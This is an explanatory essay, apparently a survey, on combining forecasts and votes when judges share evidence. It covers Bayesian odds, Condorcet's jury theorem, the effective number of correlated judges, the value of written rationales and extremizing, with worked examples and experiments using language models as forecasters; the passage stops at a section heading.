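# Combining Reasoned Judgments and Counting Votes: Independent and Redundant Reasons in Group Forecasts

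## What does a vote leave out?

Judgment aggregation combines several judgments of one question into a single answer. For example, a jury votes on guilt, a committee averages its members' forecasts, or a developer asks several language models the same question and takes the most common answer. The aggregator is the rule, person or model that combines the judgments. Many aggregators receive only conclusions, either a vote ("yes" or "no") or a probability, without reasons. Others receive argued judgments, which give the reasons for each conclusion. How much the reasons add depends largely on whether the people who agree have separate reasons for agreeing.

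### Three analysts, two answers

*Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (Bara, 2026) describes two teams of three analysts who all predict that a firm will default. In the first team, one analyst has examined the firm's audited accounts, another has payment data from its banks, and the third has interviewed its major suppliers. The analysts in the second team write different, detailed arguments but take them all from the same credit-rating report. Suppose all six put the probability of default at 70%, and 50% was reasonable before anyone reported. An aggregator that receives only the numbers gets 70, 70 and 70 from either team. But the first team's combined evidence can support about 93%, while the second team's single report supports 70%.

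The calculation is easiest in odds, that is, the probability of default divided by the probability of no default. The starting probability, or prior, is 50%, so the prior odds are 1. Bayes' rule then has a simple form:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing the evidence if the firm will default, divided by the probability of seeing it if the firm will not. An analyst who moves from 50% to 70% on reading the accounts has moved the odds from 1 to 0.7/0.3, or 7/3, so the accounts have a likelihood ratio of 7/3. The payment data and the interviews each have the same ratio. If the three are conditionally independent, their ratios multiply to (7/3)³, or about 12.7. Starting from odds of 1, this gives odds of 12.7 to 1, which is a probability of 12.7/13.7, or about 92.7%.

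Many authors prefer logarithms, which turn multiplication into addition. The log odds of a probability p are ln(p/(1−p)). A probability of 50% has log odds of 0, and each analyst with separate grounds adds ln(7/3), or 0.85. Three such analysts bring the total to 2.54, which again corresponds to a probability of 92.7%. Evidence against default would be subtracted.

Now take the analysts who share the rating report, and assume that each took the same thing from it. Anyone who has heard one of them already knows what the report implies. The other two would go on to announce 70% whether or not the firm was going to default, so their announcements have a likelihood ratio of 1 and add nothing to the log odds. The total stays at 0.85, or 70%. (Two readers of one document can also notice different things in it, as Bara points out, and then the second reader does add something. A formula for overlapping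 judgments covers the ground between the two extremes.)

The difference between 93% and 70% comes from assuming conditional independence. Two reports are conditionally independent if, once the true outcome is fixed, knowing one does not help to predict the other. Good reports are not independent outright, because they both tend to follow the truth. If two analysts can only say "default" or "no default" and are each right 70% of the time, the chance that the second will say "default" is 50% before anyone speaks. After the first says "default", it rises to 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3, or 58%. But for a listener who already knows that the firm will default, the chance that the second analyst says so is 70%, whatever the first said. Conditional independence fails when the analysts share a rating report, because even a listener who knows the outcome can then tell the second answer from the first.

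The 93% also depends on the prior, because a reported probability combines an analyst's evidence with the probability they started from. If only 10% of comparable firms default, and each analyst knew this but still arrived at 70%, each must have found evidence with a likelihood ratio of 21. Three independent findings of that strength raise the probability to 99.9%. If instead 70% of comparable firms default, analysts who announce 70% may have learned nothing, and the combined figure is 70%.

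Easwaran, Fenton-Glynn and colleagues (2016), in *Updating on the Credences of Others*, defend multiplying the reported odds as a rule of thumb for people with independent evidence and equal reliability. With an even prior, this gives the 92.7% above. Averaging, the better-known rule, gives 70% for both teams. An average always lies between the members' lowest and highest probabilities, and Martini and Sprenger (2015), in their survey *Opinion Aggregation and Individual Expertise*, call this a natural constraint on the group's probability. But they also assume that all members have the same information and differ only in judgment, as in the credit-report team. For the team with three separate sources, averaging discards most of the evidence. Neither rule can be right for both teams, and Bara proves that no other rule that uses only the reports can be either.

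### What the mistake costs

Forecasters measure such errors with scoring rules. The Brier score is the squared difference between the announced probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. The log score is minus the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. Lower is better on both scores, and a forecaster does best on average by announcing the probability that the evidence supports. The log score penalizes confident errors much more heavily and has no upper limit, so a forecaster who announces 0% for something that then happens gets an infinitely bad score.

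Here are the average scores for the two teams, depending on which figure the aggregator announces.

| What the analysts relied on | Aggregator announces 70% | Aggregator announces 92.7% |
|---|---|---|
| Three separate sources | Brier 0.119, log 0.419 | Brier 0.068, log 0.261 |
| One shared report | Brier 0.210, log 0.611 | Brier 0.262, log 0.838 |

An aggregator that always announced 50% would have a Brier score of 0.250 and a log score of 0.693. The aggregator that counts one credit report three times does worse than that. The opposite mistake, treating three sources as one, worsens the Brier score by the same amount, about 0.05. The log score penalizes triple counting more heavily, by 0.23 compared with 0.16 for the opposite mistake.

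Bara measured this effect with a small language model that read invented memos about a company's quarterly revenue. The average log score of an aggregator that treated every report as independent worsened from 5.57 with one report per company to 18.63 with 32 reports drawn from the same memo. (These forecasts were for a quantity, so the scale differs from that of the table.) An aggregator that accounted for the common memo went only from 5.57 to 5.81. When 16 reports each had their own memo, the two aggregators scored almost identically, 4.584 and 4.585, so the wrong assumption caused the loss of accuracy, not the number of reports. The test used only one small model and synthetic memos, and the size of the effect may well differ elsewhere.

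### Condorcet's jury theorem

The best-known case for counting votes goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet's theorem of 1785, which Dietrich and Spiekermann (2021) state in modern terms in *Jury Theorems*, their entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Suppose a question has two possible answers, one of them correct, and each voter has the same probability p, greater than one half, of being right, independently of the other voters. Then the probability that the majority is right rises toward 1 as the group grows (taking odd numbers, to avoid ties).

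If three voters are each right 70% of the time, independently of one another, their majority is right 78.4% of the time (0.343 for all three being right plus 0.441 for exactly two). A majority of five is right 83.7% of the time, and a majority of eleven is right 92.2% of the time. But if all the voters copy their answer from one rating report that is right 70% of the time, the majority is right 70% of the time, however many voters there are.

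The 78.4% is the majority's reliability before anyone has seen how the votes fall, while the earlier 92.7% applies only when the vote is unanimous. Three independent voters are unanimous 37% of the time. The other 63% of the time they split two to one, and then the majority is right in only 70% of cases, because the dissenter's vote cancels one of the other two. A reader told only "guilty, by majority" can't tell whether the vote was unanimous or split.

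Dietrich and Spiekermann argue that votes can be dependent even in a secret ballot, where nobody can copy a neighbour. Voters who never meet may have heard the same witness, learned the same methods or sat in the same hot room, and any such common cause tends to make them right or wrong together. The usual modern version of the theorem requires only that votes be independent given the true answer, as in the analysts' example, but votes swayed by the same lying witness fail that condition too.

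We could go further and hold all the common causes fixed, including the evidence, so that votes cast in secret are independent. But the theorem's other assumption, that each voter is more likely right than wrong, fails when the shared evidence is misleading, and adding voters then makes a wrong majority more likely. Dietrich and Spiekermann's repair assumes only that circumstances that help voters are at least as common as those that mislead them to the same degree. Larger groups still do better under this assumption, but their accuracy no longer approaches 100%. As the group grows, the probability that the majority is right approaches the probability that circumstances favour the truth plus half the probability that they are neutral. This seems to me by far the most believable form of the theorem. In it, the evidence limits the group's accuracy, and a vote count does not measure the quality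 of that evidence.

### Sources, inferences and strength

The missing information is of several kinds, and an aggregator may have some of it without the rest.

The most obvious thing a vote leaves out is which sources the judges used. The sources affect the forecast, as the example of the analysts shows, and also how it should change if one of them proves unreliable. If the rating agency withdraws its report, the credit-report team has no evidence left and its forecast returns to 50%. If the bank data turn out to be faulty, the other team still has two sources, and its forecast drops only from 92.7% to 84.5%. An aggregator that kept only the numbers cannot make either correction.

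A vote also leaves out how each judge got from the source to the conclusion. Two analysts can read the same accounts, and one may notice a loan that falls due in March while the other takes it for an ordinary expense. Kearl (2023), in *Evidentialism and the Problem of Basic Competence*, discusses cases in which two people seem justified in drawing different inferences from the same evidence merely because they have different competences. A list of sources would not show these differences, or that two analysts had made the same mistake in the same spreadsheet.

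Finally, a conclusion doesn't show how strong each reason is. A "yes" vote may mean 51% or 99%, and even a probability shows only the combined strength of the reasons. For example, starting from even odds, one analyst has seen late payments, with a likelihood ratio of 7 in favour of default, and a shareholder's pledge of new money, with a ratio of 1/3. The product is 7/3, so this analyst reports 70%. A colleague has seen suppliers demanding cash in advance (a ratio of 7) and the same pledge (1/3), and also reports 70%. Multiplying their reported odds gives 84.5%, but counts the pledge twice. If the three facts are conditionally independent, the right product is 7 × 7 × 1/3, which gives 94.2%. Double counting makes the group underconfident here because the shared reason is evidence against default. Nobody could tell this from two reports of 70%, or even from a note that the analysts' sources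 overlap "in part".

### Does a good argument make its supporters irrelevant?

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in a 2007 blog post, *Argument Screens Off Authority*, that an aggregator with all the reasons would have very little need for the votes. He imagines a famous geologist and a fourteen-year-old delinquent who each make a surprising claim about rocks. If neither gives an argument, a listener sensibly believes the geologist. But if both present full and equally good technical cases, with references that check out, and the listener can follow them, the geologist has at best a minor advantage. A listener who knows the speakers' credentials, however, still has every reason to want their arguments.

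Yudkowsky explains the asymmetry with a garden sprinkler. When it runs, the pavement is slippery with probability 90%. It runs during a tenth of the night, so someone who knows only that it is night should say 9%. Someone who knows that it is night and that the sprinkler is running should say 90%, exactly as if they had not known the hour. The night affects the pavement only through the sprinkler, and so knowledge of the sprinkler "screens off" the night. Authority works the same way, on his account. The truth of a claim gives rise to good arguments for it, and the arguments give rise to expert belief. In symbols:

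P(truth | argument, expert belief) = P(truth | argument)

The same reasoning applies to the number of experts. If a thousand experts believe something because of one argument, their agreement is evidence that the argument is good, but a listener who fully understands the argument no longer needs that evidence.

*Do Judgments Screen Evidence?* (Weatherson 2009) raises a related puzzle about a single person who has drawn a conclusion from some evidence. Her judgment looks like evidence too, since she is rational and rational people's judgments tend to be right. But she made the judgment only because of the evidence, so counting both would be double counting. Perhaps, then, one screens off the other. Weatherson argues that the judgment does not screen off the evidence. If it did, the person could forget her reasons after reaching a conclusion and be no worse informed.

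The equation seems sound as probability theory, but "argument" has to include everything that convinced the expert. In a comment on the post, the economist Robin Hanson objected that the arguments people present are often a small fraction of what convinced them. Yudkowsky agreed, but still thought that people rely too much on authority where they could partly assess the arguments. He concedes in the post that a good authority is more likely to know of counterevidence that the argument leaves out, and that judging a step may take intuitions that a newcomer could not acquire without the same thirty years of experience. He would trust a statement about probability slightly more from E. T. Jaynes than from himself, though he also writes that "algebra trumps authority" and reports finding a minor error in one of Jaynes's books.

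In a favourite example of philosophers, chicken-sexers learn to tell male chicks from female ones without being able to explain how, though Easwaran and colleagues describe this lore as not entirely accurate. If one chicken-sexer is 70% confident that a chick is male and another is 90% confident, an aggregator that required a rationale would discard the only evidence there is. If the two respond to different cues, and the chick was equally likely to be male or female beforehand, the combined probability that it is male should be 95.5%. If they respond to the same cue, the second opinion adds much less information, but the chicken-sexers can't say whether their cues are the same.

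Votes can also serve as a check on reasoning. Easwaran and colleagues borrow a case from the philosopher David Christensen, in which a doctor works out a drug dose and, knowing how easily calculations go wrong, is 97% confident of it. An equally qualified colleague, asked for an independent opinion, is 96% confident of the same dose. The doctor should become more confident, although the average of the two figures is only 96.5%. The two may well have looked at the same chart, but the colleague's opinion still adds a second run of the calculation. Even a complete written argument cannot replace that second run, because its reader may overlook the same error as its writer.

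This seems to me the stronger half of the reply, since it applies even to mathematics, where everything relevant is on the page. Suppose that one in five long proofs contains a flaw, that a referee always passes a sound proof, and that a referee misses a flaw half the time. After one referee has passed a proof, the chance of a flaw is 11%. After three referees working separately have passed it, the chance is 3%. If all three ran the same checking software and reported its verdict, the chance is still 11%.

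## How much is another judgment worth when its grounds overlap?

Three referees who check a proof with the same software provide only one check between them, rather than the three they would provide by working separately. Most groups fall between these extremes. Economists who forecast inflation read the same official statistics but talk to different firms, so each new forecast repeats much of the information in the others and adds a little. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, measure how much it adds by calculating the smaller number of independent judges who would provide the same information as the overlapping group.

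### The effective number of judgments

Suppose m economists each estimate next year's inflation, and each estimate is the true figure plus an error. The errors follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) around zero, with the same variance v, the average squared error. Any two economists' errors have the same correlation, ρ, which measures how much their grounds overlap. It is 0 when their errors are independent and 1 when they all make the same error.

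Since the economists are interchangeable, the best way to combine their estimates is a plain average. The variance of a sum of m errors consists of m variances and m(m−1) covariances, one for each ordered pair, and each covariance equals ρv. Dividing by m² gives the error variance of the average:

v × [1 + (m−1)ρ] / m

The average of n independent economists of the same accuracy would have an error variance of v/n. Clemen and Winkler set the two variances equal, as Broomell and Budescu, in *Why Are Experts Correlated?*, recount, and solve for n:

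n = m / [1 + (m−1)ρ]

This is the effective number of judgments. For 16 judgments with ρ = 0.33, the denominator is 1 + 15 × 0.33, or 5.95, and the effective number is about 2.7. As m grows, the effective number approaches 1/ρ, here about 3, so a thousand such economists are worth about as much as three independent ones.

| Overlap ρ | 2 judgments | 4 judgments | 16 judgments | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
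| 0.10 | 1.8 | 3.1 | 6.4 | 10 |
| 0.33 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 2.7 | 3.0 |
| 0.60 | 1.25 | 1.4 | 1.6 | 1.7 |
| 0.80 | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.25 |

The value of each added judgment falls quickly. With ρ = 0.33, the second adds 0.50 to the effective number, the third 0.30 and the sixteenth 0.02. Clemen and Winkler call the upper bounds "remarkably low", and Morrison and Schmittlein (1991), in *How Many Forecasters Do You Really Have?*, describe the contribution of another correlated expert as "usually very little".

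An outsider whose errors are independent of the 16 economists' errors adds far more than another member of the original circle. If the aggregator weights everyone properly, the outsider raises the effective number by 1, to 3.7, while a seventeenth member of the circle would add less than 0.02. Even an outsider with twice the error variance would add 0.5. Broomell and Budescu credit a 1978 paper by Hogarth with the practical rule that a new expert who lowers the group's average correlation can be a better addition than the most accurate expert available.

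Broomell and Budescu collect figures showing that ρ can be high in practice. Correlations between experts ran from 0.84 to 0.97 in sports forecasting, from 0.82 to 0.96 in economic modelling and from 0.76 to 0.79 in medicine. In another study, thirteen managers and sales staff at *Time* magazine used the same five pieces of information to forecast how many pages the magazine would sell in a year, and their forecasts had an average correlation of 0.60. Broomell and Budescu infer that consulting many experts is often not worthwhile.

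The correlation in the formula is between the forecasters' errors, not their forecasts. Good forecasts are also correlated because they rise and fall with the truth. If the variance of the truth is nine times that of each forecaster's errors, two forecasters with uncorrelated errors will produce forecasts with a correlation of 0.9, and averaging them will still halve the error variance.

Broomell and Budescu's model suggests why the overlap may be large even among people who think differently. Each judge forms a weighted average of the same indicators and adds some random error. Suppose two analysts see the same two indicators, and one gives the first indicator two thirds of the weight while the other gives it one third. Without random error, their forecasts have a correlation of 0.8 if the indicators are uncorrelated, and 0.93 if the indicators have a correlation of 0.5. Random error lowers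 the correlation between forecasts, so judges who rarely agree may be careless rather than independent.

The same formula works for probabilities if the judges' log odds are normally distributed. *Tell Me Why* (Srinivasan, Karger and colleagues, 2025) proves that with an even prior, the aggregator should add up the judges' log odds and divide by 1 + (m−1)ρ. If three analysts each put the probability of default at 70%, their log odds sum to 2.54. With an overlap ρ of 0.33, dividing by 1.66 gives 1.53, or a probability of 82%. The probability would be 70% if the analysts shared one report and 92.7% if they had separate sources. The result is exact only if all the judges are equally accurate and every pair overlaps to the same degree.

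### Jurors who hear the same trial

The ceiling on the majority's accuracy comes from what the judges have in common. Jurors share the evidence presented at trial, and the law generally forbids them to use anything they learned elsewhere. Dietrich and List (2004), in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, therefore assume that guilt or innocence affects the votes only through this shared evidence. Condorcet's theorem would suit a jury in which each juror had inspected the crime scene from a different angle and found a new item of evidence, and the majority's accuracy could approach 100% only if the supply of such items were endless.

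Such votes, like those in the lying witness case, fail Condorcet's independence condition. An observer who knows the defendant is guilty and watches ten jurors vote "not guilty" will expect the eleventh to do the same.

Dietrich and List also define competence differently: a competent juror is more likely than not to vote as an ideal observer of the same evidence would. The ideal observer can still be wrong, for example if the wind has blown an innocent person's hair to the crime scene. As the jury grows, the majority becomes almost certain to agree with the ideal observer, so the probability that the majority is right approaches the probability that the evidence supports the correct verdict.

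Suppose the evidence points the right way in 90% of trials, and each juror reads it as the ideal observer would 70% of the time. A single juror is then right 66% of the time (0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3). A majority vote of eleven jurors is right 84% of the time, and adding more jurors can't raise this above 90%.

The limit also applies to what a court can conclude from a verdict. If half of all defendants are guilty, a unanimous "guilty" from twelve of these jurors raises the probability of guilt to just under 90%. Ten million unanimous jurors would raise it no further, so a court that required 95% could never convict. Someone who treated the twelve as independent, each right 66% of the time, would calculate 99.97%. If 80% of defendants are guilty, a large unanimous jury can raise the probability to 97%. In a very large jury, unanimity is no stronger evidence than a 70% majority, because either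 result leaves no doubt about which way the evidence points.

Earlier models of dependent votes described jurors who followed an opinion leader or belonged to the same school of thought. As long as the votes were not too highly correlated, the majority still approached certainty as the group grew, only more slowly. A shared body of evidence instead lowers the limit on how accurate the majority can become. Adding members can therefore make up for slow progress but not for bad evidence.

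### Copies, readings and sources

Jurors who share their evidence still gain something from one another, because each may misread it in a different way. Bara separates the two kinds of error in a model of numerical reports:

report = truth + source error + reading error

All reports from one source share a source error, which has variance σ². For now, each report also has its own reading error, with variance ν². How much additional reports help then depends on how they were produced.

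| How the reports came about | Error variance of the average of m reports | With unlimited reports |
|---|---|---|
| Copies of a single report | σ² + ν² | σ² + ν² |
| Separate readings of one source | σ² + ν²/m | σ² |
| A separate source for each report | (σ² + ν²)/m | 0 |

For separate readings of one source, the effective number is again m/[1 + (m−1)ρ], with ρ = σ²/(σ² + ν²). Here ρ, the overlap, is the share of a report's error variance that comes from the source. It is therefore higher when people read a badly flawed document accurately than when they read an excellent one carelessly.

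In Bara's revenue example, the true revenues were typically around 500, and the memos were off by about 50. The language model's reading errors were larger, about 71, so ρ was 0.33 and a single report was typically off by about 87. If the reading errors were independent, averaging two readings of the same memo would reduce the typical error to 71, and averaging sixteen would reduce it to 53, but no number of readings could reduce it below 50. Averaging one reading from each of sixteen memos, with all errors independent, would reduce it to 22.

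Counting each source only once to avoid double counting would be a mistake in this example. An aggregator that kept one report per memo and discarded the other fifteen would have an error of 87 instead of 53, because a second careful reading corrects some of the mistakes in the first. An aggregator that averaged all sixteen would get the better estimate, but it would understate that estimate's precision if it claimed only the precision of one report.

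Reports that people derive entirely from one document still cannot together contain more information about the outcome than the document did. This follows from the data-processing inequality. Readers can exceed this limit only by adding information from elsewhere. Bara observes that a language model asked only to paraphrase a report may add such information unnoticed, by correcting the report from what it learned in training. To rule this out, he used invented companies and checked that the model could not guess their revenue from their names alone.

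### Thirty-two reports from one memo

Each memo in the experiments gave three figures: one division's revenue, a second division's revenue as a percentage of the first's, and a third division's growth over a stated earlier figure. The model had to work out the total, which no memo stated. Bara estimated the error variances on 100 companies and ran his main tests on 300 others.

In the first test, each company had one memo, and the number of reports on it rose from 1 to 32. One aggregator treated the reports as independent and gave a 95% interval, a range that should contain the true revenue 95% of the time. The interval contained it 94.0% of the time with one report but only 26.3% of the time with 32 reports, when the typical error was 5.5 times the aggregator's estimate. An aggregator that used the shared-source formula gave intervals that contained the true revenue between 85% and 94% of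 the time.

In the second test, Bara kept the number of reports at 16 and varied the number of memos behind them from 1 to 16. With one memo, the intervals from the aggregator that treated the reports as independent were right 40% of the time, compared with 86% for the aggregator that accounted for the shared memo. With 16 memos, both aggregators' intervals were right 92.7% of the time.

Even the better aggregator's intervals were right less than 95% of the time when it had many reports from one memo. Bara found that this was because the model kept misreading the memo in the same way. Averaging 32 readings instead of relying on one cut the error variance only from 9,177 to 7,510, whereas with independent reading errors it should have fallen from 7,627 to 2,678. He estimated the correlation between the reading errors at 0.72, and an aggregator that allowed for this had intervals that were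 right between 94.0% and 95.3% of the time. He tried this correction only after seeing the simpler version fail and labels it exploratory, although he estimated its parameters on the separate set of 100 companies.

If reading errors have correlation γ, the total overlap is (σ² + γν²)/(σ² + ν²). Here, that correlation raises the overlap from 0.33 to 0.81, so sixteen reports are worth about 1.2 independent ones instead of 2.7. The case against counting each source once is therefore sound in principle but weak for repeated runs of one model, where counting once is close to correct. A second reader is worth having if its mistakes differ from the first reader's, but in these tests they mostly did not.

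Bara's paper is a preprint, and its one small model was unreliable at arithmetic, so the 0.72 may reflect repeated mistakes that a stronger model would not make. Bara also tried a larger model, but it had no randomness setting, and he judged that it could not produce independent repeated readings. Errors of more than three standard deviations were also more common than under a normal distribution (1.2% instead of 0.27%).

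### Reasons that work only together

The effective number is calculated as if each judgment were partly old and partly new, but some reasons are informative only when combined. Suppose each house of a parliament has passed one of two versions of a bill, which will become law this year only if the versions match. Each house was equally likely to choose either version, independently of the other. One analyst knows only that the upper house passed the first version, and another knows only that the lower house passed the second. Each correctly gives the bill a 50% chance, but together they know that it has failed because the versions differ.

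An aggregator cannot recover this from the two probabilities alone. Each analyst's log odds are 0, so averaging them, adding them or correcting them for overlap always gives 50%. An aggregator with access to the reasons could also miss it if it tested them one at a time and dropped those that left the forecast unchanged, because it would drop both.

A reason can therefore have little value on its own without being redundant. The upper house's choice is uninformative by itself, but it settles the outcome for a listener who knows the lower house's choice. Bara's definition accounts for this by calling a report redundant if it adds no information about the outcome once the other reports are known. That includes what information theorists call synergistic information, which emerges only when the reports are combined.

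The example also shows that reports can fail to be conditionally independent without repeating each other. Before anyone knows the outcome, the two houses' choices are independent. Given that the bill became law, either choice reveals the other, so conditional independence fails completely, yet the two reports are worth much more together than apart. A milder version can occur with numerical estimates. If one economist tends to be too high when another is too low, so that their errors have a correlation of −0.5, the formula gives the pair an effective number of 2/(1 − 0.5), or 4.

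### What rationales add

Hearing the reasons solves the problem of the bill at once. Srinivasan and colleagues study a narrower benefit of rationales, that they let a listener subtract what others have already said. (They built the model to support a scheme for paying experts to explain themselves.)

In the model, experts report one after another, and each sees all the earlier reports. An expert's information consists of separate pieces, some of which other experts also have. Each piece shifts the log odds, and the expert's own judgment reflects the sum of these shifts. A probability alone reveals only the sum, but a rationale reveals the pieces, so a listener can divide each expert's information into a redundant part, which earlier experts have already revealed, and a residual part, which is new. The residual parts are conditionally independent, so adding their shifts to the prior log odds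 gives exactly the right answer.

Two analysts start from an even prior, and each reports a 70% probability of default, or log odds of 0.85. Both have read the same rating report, and each also has one private fact. In one case, the rating report adds 1.25 to the log odds and each private fact subtracts 0.4. The correct total is 1.25 − 0.4 − 0.4 = 0.45, a probability of 61%. In another case, the rating report is neutral and each private fact adds 0.85, so the correct total is 1.7, or 85%. An aggregator given only the two probabilities and an overlap of 0.5 must give the same answer in both cases. The formula gives 76%, which is the best available guess but wrong in each case.

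Srinivasan and colleagues calculate how far the log odds move toward the truth on average. One expert moves them by τ on average. Without rationales, m experts move them by τ times the effective number of judgments, which matches the earlier formula. With rationales, the movement depends on how quickly the new information from each added expert shrinks, which the overlap between pairs of experts does not determine. At one extreme, all the experts share a single piece of information, and everything else each of them knows is new. At the other, each added expert's new information is smaller than the previous expert's by the same proportion. The table gives the average movement for ρ = 0.5, where that proportion is one half.

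| Experts heard | Without rationales | With rationales, new parts shrink | With rationales, new parts stay the same size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.33τ | 1.5τ | 1.5τ |
| 3 | 1.5τ | 1.75τ | 2τ |
| 10 | 1.82τ | 2.00τ | 5.5τ |

Rationales increase the movement by an eighth for two experts and by between a sixth and a third for three. Srinivasan and colleagues prove that the larger movement improves the expected log score and doesn't just add confidence.

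Without rationales, the movement can never exceed 2τ, which is the same ceiling as 1/ρ. Rationales remove this ceiling only if the experts still have new evidence to offer. When all the experts share one piece of evidence, someone who hears only their sums can't tell whether a high average comes from that piece or from the private ones, and adding experts doesn't help. Rationales separate the shared piece from the private evidence, which can then accumulate without limit. But when each additional expert has less new evidence to offer, rationales only get the group to the ceiling sooner, so that three experts who explain themselves are worth seven who don't. Similarly, when the experts have all read a single memo, a rationale that shows the working may expose an arithmetic slip, but it can't correct an error in the memo.

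These figures describe ideal rationales, where experts truthfully reveal all their pieces and listeners identify the shared ones without error. Srinivasan and colleagues did not test the model on people or language models. The experts in the model also never make mistakes in reasoning, so it leaves out the benefit of readers catching such mistakes in a rationale.

The model implies that rationales add nothing when ρ is 0 or 1, but only for a listener who already knows ρ. If the experts share nothing, that listener can add up their log odds. If they share everything, their judgments are identical, and the listener can take any one of them. The two teams of analysts who all put the probability of default at 70% were examples of these cases. The right answer was 93% for the team that shared nothing and 70% for the team that shared everything. Bara proved that a listener cannot tell from the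 reports alone which case applies, so a listener who does not know ρ has the most to gain from rationales when ρ is 0 or 1.

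## Can shared grounds be detected from votes and probabilities?

Bara proves that reports alone do not reveal shared grounds, using only two reports on one yes-or-no question. Suppose "yes" and "no" are equally likely beforehand, each report is right 70% of the time, and both say "yes". If the second report is a copy of the first, the probability of "yes" is 0.70. If the two are conditionally independent, it is 0.7²/(0.7² + 0.3²), or about 0.845.

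An aggregator that sees only the reports sees the same thing in both cases, so it has to give the same answer in both. The two correct answers are 0.145 apart, and any number is at least half that distance from one of them. Every possible answer is therefore wrong by at least 0.072 in one of the cases. Choosing an answer at random doesn't help, because its average distances from 0.70 and from 0.845 still add up to at least 0.145. For two reports that are each right with probability p, the smallest unavoidable error is

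p(1−p)(2p−1) / (2[p² + (1−p)²])

With two reports, the unavoidable error is never more than about 0.075, but it grows with the number of reports. When three analysts all say 70%, the correct answer is 70% if they share the same evidence and 92.7% if their evidence is independent, so the unavoidable error is about 0.11.

The theorem shows that no rule given only the reports and their reliability can be correct in both cases, but a rule can still make a sensible guess. If half of all such pairs are copies, for example, the best answer is 75%. (Copies always agree and independent reports agree only 58% of the time, so agreement raises the probability of copying from 50% to 63%.) That answer is right on average over many pairs, but it is too high for each copied pair and too low for each independent pair.

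The theorem also concerns a single question. Two independent reporters who are each right 70% of the time would agree on ten questions in a row only 0.4% of the time, so ten agreements are strong evidence of copying, even if nobody learns the right answers. But this works only if the aggregator knows how reliable the reporters are. Two independent reporters who are each right 99% of the time would agree on all ten 82% of the time.

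### Learning from past errors

If the same forecasters have answered many questions whose outcomes are known, an aggregator can measure how often they were wrong together. Bara did this with his 100 calibration companies. The estimates are imprecise when there are few past questions. If two forecasters' errors have a correlation of 0.33 over 20 questions, a 95% interval for the true correlation runs from about −0.13 to 0.67. With fifteen forecasters, there are 105 such correlations to estimate, one for each pair.

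Yes-or-no votes are even harder to work with, because correlations between pairs of voters do not show how three or more behave together. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) describes an aggregator for language models that counts how often each combination of votes occurred with each correct answer. Thirteen models can produce 8,192 combinations, so a record of 1,000 questions leaves most of them unseen. A simpler method gives each voter the weight ln(p/(1−p)), where p is the voter's past accuracy. These weights are best if errors are independent, but they give two copies of one voter twice the combined weight they should have.

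Often no usable record exists. *Forecast Aggregation via Peer Prediction* (2019) points out that a record requires known outcomes and a consistent pool of forecasters, and that data from crowdsourcing platforms are hard to get.

Douven (2026), in *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, tested the method with 15 language models on questions from Manifold Markets, a play-money forecasting site. He fitted weights for the models on 160 older questions and tried them on 94 questions that were settled after all the models' training data ended. The plain average of the models' probabilities had a Brier score of 0.313, and the weighted combination scored 0.241. Douven attributes the improvement to differences in the models' errors. The size of a model's weight had a rank correlation of 0.48 with the independence of its errors and almost none (−0.08) with its accuracy.

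I find this explanation less convincing than the improvement. Always forecasting 50% would have scored 0.250, so ignoring these overconfident models would have achieved most of the gain. The weighted combination did contain some information, since it gave a true statement a higher probability than a false one 63% of the time, compared with 50% for the plain average. But with only 15 models, a correlation of 0.48 or stronger arises by chance about 7% of the time.

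The study also shows that a track record can mislead when the questions change. Some models' training data probably included the outcomes of older questions. Claude Opus 4.6 ranked second on the original set of 208 questions and ninth on the 94 later ones, while the much smaller LLaMA 3.1 8B rose from fourteenth to sixth. Weights fitted to the older questions partly reflect memorized outcomes, which don't help forecast future events.

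### Extremizing

Even without a track record, an aggregator can correct for overly cautious averages by extremizing, which means pushing the average further from the prior. A forecaster is calibrated if, for example, the events she gives a 70% chance happen 70% of the time. The average of several calibrated forecasts is usually too cautious, because each forecaster lacks some of the others' evidence and stays closer to the prior than someone with all of it would.

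Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar (2014), in *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity*, explain how far a combined forecast should move from the average of the individual forecasts. In their partial-information model, all forecasters are calibrated and would agree if they used the same information, so their forecasts differ only because each uses a different part of the available information. The ideal forecast uses all the information that any of them used, and it tends to lie further from the average when their information overlaps less.

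Their simplest example is a basket with one fair coin and one two-headed coin. Someone draws a coin and flips it, and two forecasters who see heads each put the probability that it is the two-headed coin at 2/3. If both saw the same flip, the combined probability should still be 2/3. If they saw separate flips of the coin, it should be 4/5. The average of their forecasts is 2/3 in both cases, so it needs no adjustment if they saw the same flip but should be raised substantially if they saw separate ones.

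Extremizing often means multiplying the average log-odds by some factor. With an even prior and the normal model of overlapping judgments, the right factor is the effective number of judgments. For the three analysts, this ranges from 1 if they all relied on one shared report to 3 if they used separate sources. Choosing the factor therefore requires an estimate of how much the judgments overlap, which extremizing cannot provide.

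The push also has to start from the right prior. Many versions move the average toward 0 or 1, whichever is closer. Suppose only 10% of comparable firms default, and three analysts with separate evidence each say 20%. Each estimate is above 10%, so all three analysts have found evidence of default, and the correct combined probability is 56%. Multiplying the average log odds by 3 and ignoring the prior would give 1.5%.

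Even knowing that forecasters have entirely separate information does not always determine the right combined probability. Satopää and colleagues show this with an abstract example, restated here in terms of firms. Suppose firms are equally likely to be young or old and, independently of age, equally likely to export or not. One analyst knows only that a firm is young, another knows only that it exports, and each correctly gives it a 60% chance of default. The default rate among young exporters could be anything from 20% to 100%, depending on how age and exporting interact.

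Satopää and colleagues cite evidence that extremizing can improve forecasts of international events. It can also worsen forecasts by adding to existing overconfidence, as it did with Douven's language models. Averaging log odds instead of probabilities is a mild form of extremizing, since it gives very confident forecasts more influence. For forecasts of 50% and 99%, it gives 91% instead of 74.5%. Among the ten larger models that Douven accessed online, averaging log odds worsened the Brier score on the 94 later questions from 0.312 to 0.360.

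### Asking forecasters what others will say

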